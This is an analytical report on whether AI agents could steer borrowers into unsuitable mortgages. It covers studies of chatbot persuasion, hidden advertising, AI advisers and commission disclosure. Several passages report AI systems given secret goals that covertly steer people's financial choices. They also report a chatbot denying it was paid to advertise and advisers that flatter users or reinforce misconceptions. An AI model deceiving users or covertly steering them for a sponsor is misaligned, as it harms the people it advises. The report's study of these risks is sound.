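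After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The stakes were also low, since most participants took $1 over a book that cost $7.40 on average.

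### Advertisements that look like advice

A person can notice a brand in an answer without realising that someone paid for it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. They told 179 US participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and asked them to use it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled advertisements, and some saw advertisements with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer.

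Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the chatbot had named well-known companies because they were popular, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only a few clicked on it.

People were more likely to ask the chatbot itself. About 18 participants questioned it about the advertising, and many told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A borrower can take the obvious precaution of asking an agent whether it earns a commission, but the reliability of the answer depends on the agent's instructions and on what information it has about the deployer's contracts.

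The 31 people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more helpful and credible than the 29 who used it without advertisements did. The finding that people prefer hidden advertisements comes from this result, but no participant compared the two versions, and averages from groups this small are uncertain. The pattern did not appear with the older GPT-3.5, whose advertisements were clumsier. Once participants learned about the advertising, many called it manipulative.

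Tang and colleagues put an advertisement in every answer where one was remotely relevant. A commercial service would probably include fewer, which would make them less irritating and harder to spot. The study measured opinions and did not ask anyone to choose a product, so it provides more evidence about whether people notice the advertisements than about whether the advertisements change what they choose.

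### When the adviser misunderstands the client

A borrower may also fail to notice bad advice that no sponsor paid for. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this with investments. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results for 60. Each participant read a short story about an investor with three preferences, such as regular dividends or a tolerance for risk, and then played that investor. An AI adviser running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, asked questions to learn the preferences, then discussed four stocks with the participant, who ranked them.

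The adviser identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert with the same instructions. It matched the expert for an investor seeking growth and came close for a cautious one. For a risk-taking investor who wanted undervalued companies, it identified only 53%, while the expert identified 89% and guessing would have given 50%. Some participants confused technical terms or contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes recorded preferences they never expressed.

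To judge the advice, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. For four stocks without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 10

where d is the difference between a stock's two positions. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and swapping the top two stocks gives 0.8. Participants whose adviser knew nothing about the investor averaged 0.11. With an adviser that used the preferences it had collected, the average was 0.31. It reached 0.48 when the adviser had understood more than half of the preferences but fell to −0.23 when it had not, which means that those participants tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

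That last figure is alarming, but it is based on few people, since the published averages imply that the adviser misunderstood only about seven participants in this group. Participants were also playing a role, and a real client might object sooner when an adviser gets their wishes wrong. Participants did not seem to notice the difference in quality between the two advisers. They rated both about equally on trust and usefulness, and gave the better one a significantly higher score only for the information it provided.

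Mortgages carry the same risk. If an agent wrongly concludes that a family will stay in its home for decades, it may recommend buying points whose cost the family will not recover before moving. A borrower who has never heard of points may find the agent's explanation convincing.

In a second experiment, Takayanagi and colleagues compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. Participants ranked the stocks less accurately after talking to the extroverted adviser (0.12 versus 0.26), yet they were more willing to use it again (5.5 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more emotional trust in it, but this difference was significant only among people whose preferences both advisers had correctly identified.

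The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer that expressed doubt. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that it focused on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Several participants described it as clear and cheerful, and the conscientious adviser as analytical but less confident. People seem to hear weakness in words like "might" and "could", which honest advice about an uncertain future uses often.

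The study's summary also states that users were more satisfied with the extrovert, but the difference in overall satisfaction (5.6 against 5.3) was not statistically significant. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in advice quality between the two personalities. It is plausible that the extrovert gives worse advice but satisfies users more, and this is worth testing with more people. If it is true, a company that chooses its mortgage agent's personality by customer ratings could end up with the worse adviser without intending to steer anyone.

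### Does trust lead people to follow the advice?

People can trust an adviser and still do what they had already planned. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, but average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none).

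This is good evidence that high ratings for trust do not prove influence. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the AI adviser was not instructed to push people in either direction. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with people will not change many decisions, though it can leave a household more certain that it can afford the $400,000 loan.

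Results differ when the model has a hidden goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, across questions of policy, health and finance. In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a similar local sum) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either talked to the model, which had secret instructions to favour one fund, or read cards with equally one-sided arguments.

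The conversations changed people's minds more often than the cards did and made people more likely to stake a small cash bonus on their final choice. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics had no significant further effect on either result, although it strengthened the views of people who already leaned the right way. A deployer may therefore need to give its agent only a goal, not tactics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of how to expose manipulation, cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that also found agents with hidden objectives could steer people toward harmful financial decisions without being told which tactics to use.

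Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a finding about American borrowers may not hold elsewhere.

Of these experiments, the closest to a large household decision concerned pensions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees who chose the investments in their own workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise the allocation. A bonus depended on how well the portfolio performed.

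To measure influence, the researchers placed every final portfolio on a line where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. Then

pass-through = average position after aggressive advice − average position after conservative advice

On a scale from 0 (everyone ignored the advice) to 1 (everyone followed it exactly), the estimate was 0.37. Of the participants, 81% revised their allocation, and those who did typically moved about halfway toward the recommendation. A short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

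As an illustration only, if the same share applied to loan size, recommending $400,000 to some households and $300,000 to others would lead the first group to borrow $37,000 more on average. Choosing a lender also differs from investing, because an investor can follow advice partway, while a borrower has to accept or reject the recommended lender.

Choi and colleagues told participants that an AI system had produced the recommendation, and neither version was tied to a commission. Their result shows that the content of ordinary advice affects what people choose even when they keep much of their own judgement.

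### The case that AI advice helps

The same influence can help people when the advice is sound. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2, adjusting the figures to fit simulated people with realistic incomes, job losses and investment returns. A second model turned each answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The researchers repeated this for every age from 22 to 89.

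In every age group, more than 20% of real respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all of the simulated people who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, while almost everyone in the simulation owned some, mostly through diversified funds. Two other models gave similar results.

The advice was also weak on job loss. Simulated people who lost a job cut their spending by roughly half, about as much as their income fell, even when they had savings to draw on. That would be hard for a household with a mortgage, which usually can't halve its largest bill.

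The quality of the advice depended on the request. Requests from people with lower financial literacy led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than requests from people with higher literacy. Requests from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less than those from people who had. These gaps do not measure how much anyone gained from the advice. A more detailed request, written by the researchers, made spending steadier after a job loss.

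The simulated gains are for people who follow the advice every year, but the pension experiment suggests that people would follow it only in part. Choukhmane and colleagues also distinguish between receiving advice and following it. The model in the study had no sponsor. Because the simulation does not allow borrowing, it cannot show whether the same advice would lead anyone to a better mortgage.

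There is also direct evidence that a conversation can correct costly mistakes. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people talk with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to correct the misconception, people's belief in it fell by about 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than in a group that did an unrelated task. In a separate experiment, the improvement remained ten days later.

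Without that instruction, people who talked to the chatbot did not improve on average. Among those who only discussed their misconception with it, 27.6% came to believe the misconception noticeably more strongly, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. An agent can therefore leave a borrower worse informed just by politely discussing a mistaken belief, much as the Indian insurance agents went along with whatever their customers believed.

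### What changes when the choice is a mortgage

Higher stakes could make borrowers more careful than the book readers. An overpriced mortgage can cost a household tens of thousands of dollars, while the readers were deciding about something most of them would trade for a dollar. A mortgage also takes weeks to arrange, so borrowers have time to reconsider.

Borrowers who used human brokers did not reliably shop around, even when they could have saved a lot. That gives some reason to doubt that borrowers will seek a second opinion on an AI agent's advice, although getting one now takes less effort, which might make them more likely to do it.

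Other features of a mortgage could make borrowers rely more on the agent. They have to compare rates, fees and future payments, often for the first time and sometimes with a seller waiting. The experiments tested parts of this argument, but none deliberately varied the stakes, the complexity or the time available.

| Claim | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| Higher stakes make people check more | Not tested. Salvi and colleagues list financial products as an open question |
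| Complexity makes people rely more on the agent | Tested only indirectly. Participants in the stock study mostly failed to recognise the better adviser, but the study had no simpler task for comparison |
| Urgency makes people rely more on the agent | Not tested |
| Inexperience makes people rely more on the agent | Tested in part. Less financially sophisticated people found the chatbot more credible and changed their beliefs more, but it was correcting their mistakes |
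| Months of use build trust that makes steering easier | Not tested. Salvi and colleagues studied a single shopping session |

Ross and colleagues' result on inexperience is the most relevant to first-time buyers. People who know little about finance may benefit most from an honest agent and also be the easiest for a dishonest one to mislead, but the experiment tested only a helpful agent.

A borrower who suspects steering may do nothing about it. In the earlier calculation, a full refund of $36,300 deterred steering once the chance of detection reached about 7%. If mortgage borrowers reported bias at the same 14.6% rate as the readers whose chatbot hid its intent, and all of them obtained refunds, steering would be unprofitable. But a survey asked those readers about bias a few minutes after they chose. If only one in five suspicious borrowers proved their case and got a refund, about 3%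 of steered loans would be refunded, and the deployer would still gain roughly $1,400 per steered loan on average.

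## Which AI services already earn money from borrowers' choices?

By late 2026, someone asking ChatGPT about money could encounter financial companies that earn from borrowers. Some had built apps that work inside the conversation, and others had bought advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers. Most of the money changes hands after the user has left the chat for another company's website.

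### LendingTree's mortgage app

LendingTree announced its ChatGPT app on August 4, 2026. Users enter an estimated credit score, their state and a loan amount, and the app shows how these affect the available rates, according to PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace* (2026). They can then compare personalised offers on LendingTree's website. The app itself gives no quotes from particular lenders, no preapprovals and no financial advice, according to EMARKETER's *LendingTree tests ChatGPT as a new channel for mortgage customer acquisition*.

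LendingTree generally collects its match fee when it passes a consumer's request to lenders, so it probably earns nothing from the conversation unless the user moves on to its website. Neither PYMNTS nor EMARKETER mentions a payment between LendingTree and OpenAI. On its website, LendingTree tells visitors that payments from companies may affect where and in what order offers appear, and that it does not include every lender or loan. The notice does not identify which lenders paid more.

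The app could help borrowers spot overpriced loans, because a household offered 7.25% can check whether borrowers with similar credit scores are getting 6.75%. It is less useful for judging affordability, because the inputs PYMNTS lists do not include income or existing debts, which are needed to calculate a debt-to-income ratio. The household in the earlier example could enter $400,000 and see an accurate rate for a loan that would raise its ratio to 51%.

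Home loans are a small part of LendingTree's business. In one quarter they brought in $36.2 million, less than a fifth of its insurance revenue, and profit on them fell 11% from a year earlier to $10.4 million, according to EMARKETER's *LendingTree earnings hint at the future of shopping for financial products*. Managers said language models would not make the marketplace unnecessary, but they were tracking how many visitors came from AI services. LendingTree (2026) named the ChatGPT app among its new AI products in its second-quarter results.

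Most people find such apps through OpenAI's directory or a link from the developer. OpenAI says it is testing ways to bring up relevant apps automatically during a conversation. If ChatGPT starts choosing which mortgage app to show someone who asks about rates, it will influence where that person borrows even if it never names a lender.

### Experian's credit score app

Experian, which keeps records of how people repay their debts, upgraded its UK app for ChatGPT on August 20, 2026. After signing in, users can see their credit score, the information behind it and a table comparing current accounts (everyday bank accounts). The score appears in Experian's own window within the chat, and the company says ChatGPT's model can neither see nor use it (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score*). Experian has not published a technical specification for this barrier,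 nor did it name an outside auditor in its announcement.

If the barrier works, the model cannot use poor scores to identify borrowers who might accept an expensive loan. It also cannot warn those borrowers to expect a refusal, unless they type their scores into the chat.

The table compares bank accounts, so it cannot steer anyone into a mortgage. It is unclear what banks pay Experian when a user opens an account through it. Experian has also launched a car insurance comparison app in ChatGPT, and it could easily add loans, since it says it powers 8 in 10 UK credit card applications.

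### Loan advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. They appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, but not on more expensive plans or on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. Advertisers pay OpenAI for placement. When several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI considers their relevance and the advertisers' bids, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

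ChatGPT's ad system uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants across several messages and to run the ad auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Someone who asks about a household budget, then interest rates, then closing dates is probably close to borrowing, so a lender has good reason to bid more to reach them. Users can stop the system from drawing on their past chats by turning off personalisation. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

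OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, allow approved companies to advertise mortgages, personal loans, car loans and credit cards in the United States. OpenAI decides case by case and may require proof of a licence. Financial advertising elsewhere also needs OpenAI's approval. The policies ban advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair and require all advertisements to be truthful. They don't limit the cost of an advertised loan, and nobody checks whether the loan suits the person who sees it.

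OpenAI keeps advertisements out of some conversations, including those in which a real person describes housing instability or serious financial hardship, though a passing reference may not be enough. This rule protects people better after a loan has gone wrong than before they sign for it. Someone who has missed three mortgage payments and asks ChatGPT what to do should see no advertisements. But if a household that earns $7,000 a month asks whether it can borrow $400,000, a mortgage advertisement could appear below the answer because the household is not yet in hardship.

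These rules have changed quickly. OpenAI first published them in March 2026, and in April it stopped automatically blocking advertisements in conversations about financial advice. It began opening the programme more widely to financial brands in May, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. In August, OpenAI's original announcement still ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics", as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* notes, so a borrower who relied on it would have been misled. In September, OpenAI clarified in its policies that it may refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position, which could include those of a rival mortgage adviser.

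### Are the advertisements separate from the answers?

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, are clearly labeled and do not influence the model's answers. The model does not have access to the advertisement a user is viewing unless the user shares it through a menu to ask about it.

Outside researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa collected 3,602 advertisements from ChatGPT and found them "clearly separated" from the text of the response, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This visual separation does not prove that the responses are independent of advertisers. OpenAI could still train its model to speak favorably of companies that advertise, though there is no sign that it does.

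*ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of the comparison company Natural Intelligence, which advertises on ChatGPT, cites independent studies in which advertisers also appeared in ChatGPT's own answers only about 5% of the time. This low rate suggests that buying ads does not get a company into the answers, but it is weak evidence unless we know how often ChatGPT would name the same companies if they did not advertise. A proper test would ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a lender starts advertising, and compare the answers.

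ChatGPT's advertising therefore looks more like the banner on a comparison site than the flight-booking assistant that Wu and colleagues instructed to favour its sponsors. An independent answer can still help sell a loan. If ChatGPT accurately explains why a fixed rate would suit a family, some readers may treat an advertisement for a fixed-rate lender just below the explanation as the next step.

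### Who sees them

Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial makeups, and held more than 127,000 conversations. Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. Over a difference of $10,000, that gives

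0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

so the odds were about 18% lower. If the pattern held steadily over $50,000, they would be about 64% lower. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but caution that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article by three of the researchers for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, returns to the question of who sees advertisements (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). The researchers' study does not explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have held different kinds of conversations. The study also does not show that poorer people see more advertisements for loans, because most of the advertisements collected were for consumer goods and other everyday products. But people who pay for a more expensive plan see no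 advertising, so any risk from it falls mainly on those who cannot or do not pay for one.

How often advertisements appear depends heavily on the question. The table compares the study's figures with those from two companies, SE Ranking and Evertune. Both sell services to advertisers and chose questions of commercial interest.

| Questions put to ChatGPT | Advertisements seen |
|---|---|
| Conversations held by 91 simulated accounts (Lurie and colleagues) | About 3 per 100 conversations |
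| 50,006 commercial questions (SE Ranking) | On 26% of questions |
| Questions about prices, deals or where to buy (Evertune) | On 72% of answers |
| Questions about the quality of a product or company (Evertune) | On 13% of answers |

Evertune's examples of questions about quality include a request for the personal loan company with the best customer service. A borrower who asks where to get the cheapest loan is probably more likely to see an advertisement than one who asks which lender treats its customers well. SE Ranking found that about one advertisement in seven was no closer in subject to the user's question than to a random question.

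### Comparison sites that buy the advertisements

Both lenders and comparison sites advertise loans. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* counted more than 230,000 advertisements in ChatGPT between July 22 and August 19, 2026. SoFi, a US online bank, had the largest share, at 7.1%, and the comparison site BestMoney was third, at 5.0%. These figures overstate financial companies' share of all ChatGPT advertising because a fifth of Evertune's questions were about finance. Among finance advertisements alone, SoFi ranked first and BestMoney second.

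Natural Intelligence, which owns BestMoney, told Constantin that ChatGPT advertisements already produce more than 1% of its finance conversions, even though the channel was only months old. A conversion is an action the company wants from a visitor, such as an application.

A borrower who clicks on a BestMoney advertisement in ChatGPT could go from BestMoney to LendingTree before reaching a lender. BestMoney's mortgage pages include LendingTree, which *LendingTree Review* (Pritzker, 2025) recommends for its variety of lenders, though it lists "not a direct lender" among the drawbacks. OpenAI earns money from the advertisement, and LendingTree earns money from matching the borrower with a lender. BestMoney has to recover what it paid for the advertisement, and comparison sites usually do this through fees from the companies they list.

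The price of the advertisement can then influence which loans the site promotes. Suppose a site pays $4 for each visitor from ChatGPT, and one visitor in 50 becomes a customer a lender pays for. Each such customer costs the site $200. The site loses $50 if the lender pays $150 and makes $400 if the lender pays $600, so it has a strong reason to put the higher-paying lender at the top. These figures are invented, but any site that pays for its visitors is under the same pressure. Keeping ChatGPT's answers completely independent does not reduce that pressure.

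Under OpenAI's policies, a site that refers users to other companies must say so clearly, and say that another business will provide the product, before it collects personal information. The rule does not require the site to reveal its fee or which lenders it leaves out.

### The dispute over Zillow

The best-documented complaint about a property platform and its own lender is the class action described earlier, which does not involve AI. Borrowers allege that Zillow rewarded human real estate agents for sending buyers to Zillow Home Loans.

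In June 2026, Representative Ben Cline urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to examine the "contact agent" tools on property portals and alleged steering to affiliated lenders that could raise buyers' costs. At least one other lawmaker had already asked the FTC for such a review, according to *FTC asked to review agent referral tools on real estate portals* (Han, 2026). The concern about the tools is that buyers who click the button may expect to reach the agent selling the home, but the portal sends their enquiry to someone else.

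The alleged steering relied on human agents and the design of a website. A portal could do the same with a chatbot by naming its own lender in the system prompt, and fewer people would have to cooperate. The arrangement described in the complaint depends on many agents, each of whom has to be rewarded, may refuse and can later testify. With a chatbot, the buyer would also have no individual agent to remember or sue.

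### How many borrowers use AI?

In July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies in the UK, published its Mills Review. The review found that 6% of survey respondents had shopped for or used a mortgage or other property finance in the previous 12 months, and that 18% of those had used AI during the process (Tuahene, 2026, *AI will 'relocate' intermediation, not remove it, FCA says*).

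The 18% of mortgage shoppers who used AI make up about 1% of everyone surveyed. In a survey of 5,000 people, that would be about 54 of 300 mortgage shoppers, so the 18% could easily be a few points too high or too low. "Used AI" could also mean either asking what a fixed rate is or choosing a lender on a chatbot's recommendation, and only the second gives the chatbot much chance to steer the borrower.

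Surveys of people who already use AI produce much larger numbers. PYMNTS found that 38.7% of AI users said it had fully or mostly replaced their old ways of managing money. In Experian's own survey, 62% of regular ChatGPT users said they used AI to help with their financial goals, but all 691 participants had ChatGPT on their phones. Neither survey shows how many people would let AI choose a mortgage. The FCA's research suggests people would be more cautious about that, since they trust AI more readily when less money is at stake and prefer to talk to a human about something as complex as a mortgage.

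The Mills Review also considers how AI will affect brokers and comparison sites. It says that "AI delegation may not remove intermediation so much as relocate it", with influence moving to AI agents, platforms and the services that control access to data. The review predicts that the gap in knowledge between borrowers and companies will narrow if agents make it easy to compare the whole market. It recommends that the FCA study how consumers use AI and consider a framework for authorising AI agents, identifying them and holding them accountable.

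So far in the United States, AI seems to have added an intermediary more often than it has replaced one. LendingTree and BestMoney still run much the same comparison-site businesses as before, and borrowers can now also reach them through ChatGPT.

### Why harm would be slow to appear

None of the services described here can complete a mortgage without further steps by people. LendingTree's app stops before the first quote. Gil-Dotan told Constantin that AI agents complete almost no sales in financial services, because regulation and identity checks keep a human involved. If an AI agent contributes to an unaffordable mortgage in 2026, it will most likely do so by influencing a borrower who then applies in the usual way.

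The damage from an unsuitable loan can take years to show. A borrower who used LendingTree's app in its first month and chose an adjustable-rate mortgage with the rate fixed for the first five years would not face a higher payment until the second half of 2031. Many borrowers with unaffordable loans default only when something else goes wrong, such as losing a job, and they will naturally blame the job loss.

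Even a large effect would be hard to detect in loan records. Suppose 2% of borrowers normally default within a few years, and AI advice raises that to 3%. A researcher would need about 3,800 borrowers who followed the advice and 3,800 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups would also have to be alike in other ways, which is unlikely if younger or less experienced buyers are more willing to ask a chatbot.

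The researcher would first have to find out who had followed AI advice, and even companies with a strong commercial interest in knowing cannot tell. On November 12, 2026, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, published a method for sorting sales into those that people made alone, with AI assistance, or through AI that completed the sale. Gil-Dotan says nobody in finance can yet give reliable percentages for each. When ChatGPT recommends a company and the user later visits its website, the company may record the visit as ordinary search traffic.

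OpenAI's privacy rules protect users, but they add to the difficulty because advertisers never see the conversation. A lender that receives an application through a ChatGPT advertisement does not know what the chatbot told the borrower about affordability. The only convenient copy may be in the borrower's chat history, which few people would think to keep with their mortgage papers.

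## Does telling borrowers about the commission protect them?

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and some require nothing else, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011). Disclosure costs little and leaves people free to choose. Unlike under a ban, brokers could also keep the commissions that pay for their work with small lenders. A borrower who knows about a commission can give the advice less weight, and an adviser who expects that has a reason to avoid the conflict.

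Disclosure can also protect borrowers by changing what companies do. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety warnings, where benefits came more often from companies changing their behaviour than from people reading the warnings. A deployer that has to disclose a $3,000 commission might decide not to take it.

Telling borrowers about the commission protects them only if they notice the disclosure, understand it, know how far to discount the advice and have another loan to choose. In the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain adds that the disclosure must not itself do harm.

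### Do people notice it?

US settlement papers listed everything a mortgage broker earned on a loan, but many of the borrowers Woodward and Hall studied still overpaid. In Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, about half of the participants shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

Only 2.3% of respondents knew who would contact them if they used Zillow's contact buttons, even after Zillow added an explanation, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Washington Times by Yoram Wind, an emeritus professor of marketing at the University of Pennsylvania. The buttons matter for mortgages because buyers can use the same form to ask about financing. According to Zillow's *What Happens When a Buyer Contacts a Premier Agent Partner?*, Zillow then contacts them separately about pre-approval.

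The survey is an exhibit to a court brief by CoStar (2026), which owns a rival property portal. Wind surveyed 862 users of property websites who had recently bought a home or planned to buy one soon. Each person saw one of five pages. Two showed Zillow's standard buttons, and two added that the user would connect "with a local buyer's agent who advertises on Zillow". The fifth, a control, was a listing that displayed the name and phone number of the listing agent, who represents the seller, and its button really did lead to that agent.

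| Page | Correct in their own words | Correct when choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buttons | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Buttons with added explanation | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| Control page | 34.5% | 78.9% |

If the five groups were equal in size, 2.3% is about 8 of 345 people. The open question was hard, since almost two-thirds of people failed it even on the control page, where the answer was on the screen. Wind's article leaves out the 13.7% who answered correctly when they could choose from a list.

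Wind concludes that clear labels work, but the label on the control page described a different arrangement, in which the contact button did lead to the listing agent. Someone who assumes that every contact button leads to the listing agent would be right on that page without reading the label, despite being wrong on the first four. The survey is good evidence that one added sentence did little to correct this assumption, but it did not test whether a plainer sentence, such as "This is not the seller's agent", would do better.

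Wind does not name a funder in the paper or the article. Larsen reports in *Zillow Disputes Study Claiming It Overcharges Consumers as Author Defends Conclusions* (2026) that CoStar funded a separate study, which found Zillow's own mortgages more expensive than other lenders'. That does not show that CoStar paid for the survey.

Zillow called the paper "significantly flawed" and denied steering buyers to its mortgages, according to Fox Business' *Penn professor says Zillow 'systematically deceives consumers' about agent connections*. Zillow said the buttons connect buyers with an agent who represents them, while a listing agent represents the seller. Having their own agent may be better for buyers, but it does not show that they know whom they are contacting.

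### The Federal Trade Commission's experiment

Even people who read a commission disclosure may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed that the cost estimates mortgage brokers give borrowers disclose what lenders paid the brokers, including the yield spread premium. Lenders that dealt directly with borrowers would not have had to disclose what they earned on an identical loan.

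In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, FTC economists Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested commission disclosures on about 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage, in five groups of 103 or 104. Two control groups saw only the costs of the loans. The other three also saw a disclosure of the broker's compensation. One group saw HUD's original version, one saw a revised version, and one saw the revised version with wording by FTC staff.

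All participants compared two pairs of hypothetical loans. Each pair contained a broker's loan and a direct lender's loan, but the forms did not label them as such. In one pair the broker's loan was cheaper, and in the other both loans cost the same. Participants said which loan would cost them less and which they would choose.

| Result | No payment shown | HUD's original version | Revised version | FTC staff wording |
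|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | About 90% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
| Recognised that both loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49% | 53% | 57% |

When people were shown the commission, the share who failed to identify the cheaper loan rose from about 10% to between 28% and 37%. Between 16% and 27% of those who saw the commission chose the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of those who did not. When the loans cost the same, about 60% of those who saw the commission still preferred one of them, and most of them chose the direct lender's.

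The forms already showed what each loan would cost, so the broker's payment gave participants no reason to think the loan was more expensive. FTC staff had warned that disclosing the payment would draw attention away from the cost.

In these tests, though, the broker's loan was never the more expensive one, so the experiment cannot show how well disclosure protects borrowers who are steered toward a costlier loan and would save money by avoiding it. Many participants avoided the loan with the disclosed payment even when it was the better deal. Participants could also compare both loans, which a borrower who receives a single recommendation cannot do. Lacko and Pappalardo used shortened forms to make sure people read the disclosure, and more people would probably miss it on a full form.

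### Why loan terms are easier to use

The control groups in the same experiment read shortened versions of the redesigned cost forms that left out the broker's payment, and about nine in ten found the cheaper loan. This is evidence for a different kind of disclosure, one that shows borrowers the loan's costs clearly. Lacko and Pappalardo supported the parts of HUD's reform that would make costs clearer and help borrowers compare lenders. But nobody in the experiment used the old forms, so the results cannot show how much the redesign helped. They later studied mandatory mortgage forms through interviews and another controlled experiment, published as *The Failure and Promise of Mandated Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2010).

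Borrowers can directly compare two loans of the same type by their rates and fees, because these show what they will pay. A 6.75% rate is better than a 7.25% rate if everything else is equal. A commission only hints at the adviser's motives, and it can mislead borrowers. In the UK, for example, newer banks paid brokers more on average but charged borrowers less.

But a cost form covers only the loan on offer. If the household in the earlier example receives an accurate form for the 7.25% loan, it will learn that the payment is $2,047 a month, but not that another lender charges 6.75%. The form also doesn't show whether the loan suits the household's plans.

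### How far should a borrower discount the advice?

Suppose the household learns that its agent's deployer earns $3,000 more if the household chooses one lender over another. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, how much the extra $3,000 affects the advice also depends on w, the adviser's loss when the client ends up with the worse match. Borrowers cannot know w. The table shows how the effect changes with w, assuming the adviser's estimate of the probability that a given loan fits better is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

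| Adviser's loss from a bad match (w) | Recommends the paying lender if at least this sure it fits better | Chance that a recommended loan from that lender is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 48.5% | 74% |
| $10,000 | 35% | 68% |
| $3,000 | 0% | 50% |

If the commissions were equal, the last figure would be 75%. The same truthful disclosure of $3,000 can therefore come with advice that is almost unbiased or no better than a coin toss.

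People also tend to discount biased advice too little. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants called estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had better information about the jar, suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the advisers who gained from high guesses had to disclose that incentive.

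The advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest exaggerated more than those who kept it hidden. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration, so the advisers earned more with disclosure and the estimators earned less.

In an invented example, a household can comfortably borrow $300,000, but an adviser suggests $320,000. The household doesn't know about the adviser's commission, so it trims the figure by only $5,000 and borrows $15,000 too much. If the adviser discloses the commission but suggests $335,000, and the more sceptical household trims $12,000, it borrows $23,000 too much and ends up worse off than without the disclosure. Disclosure helps here only if the household's discount grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration does.

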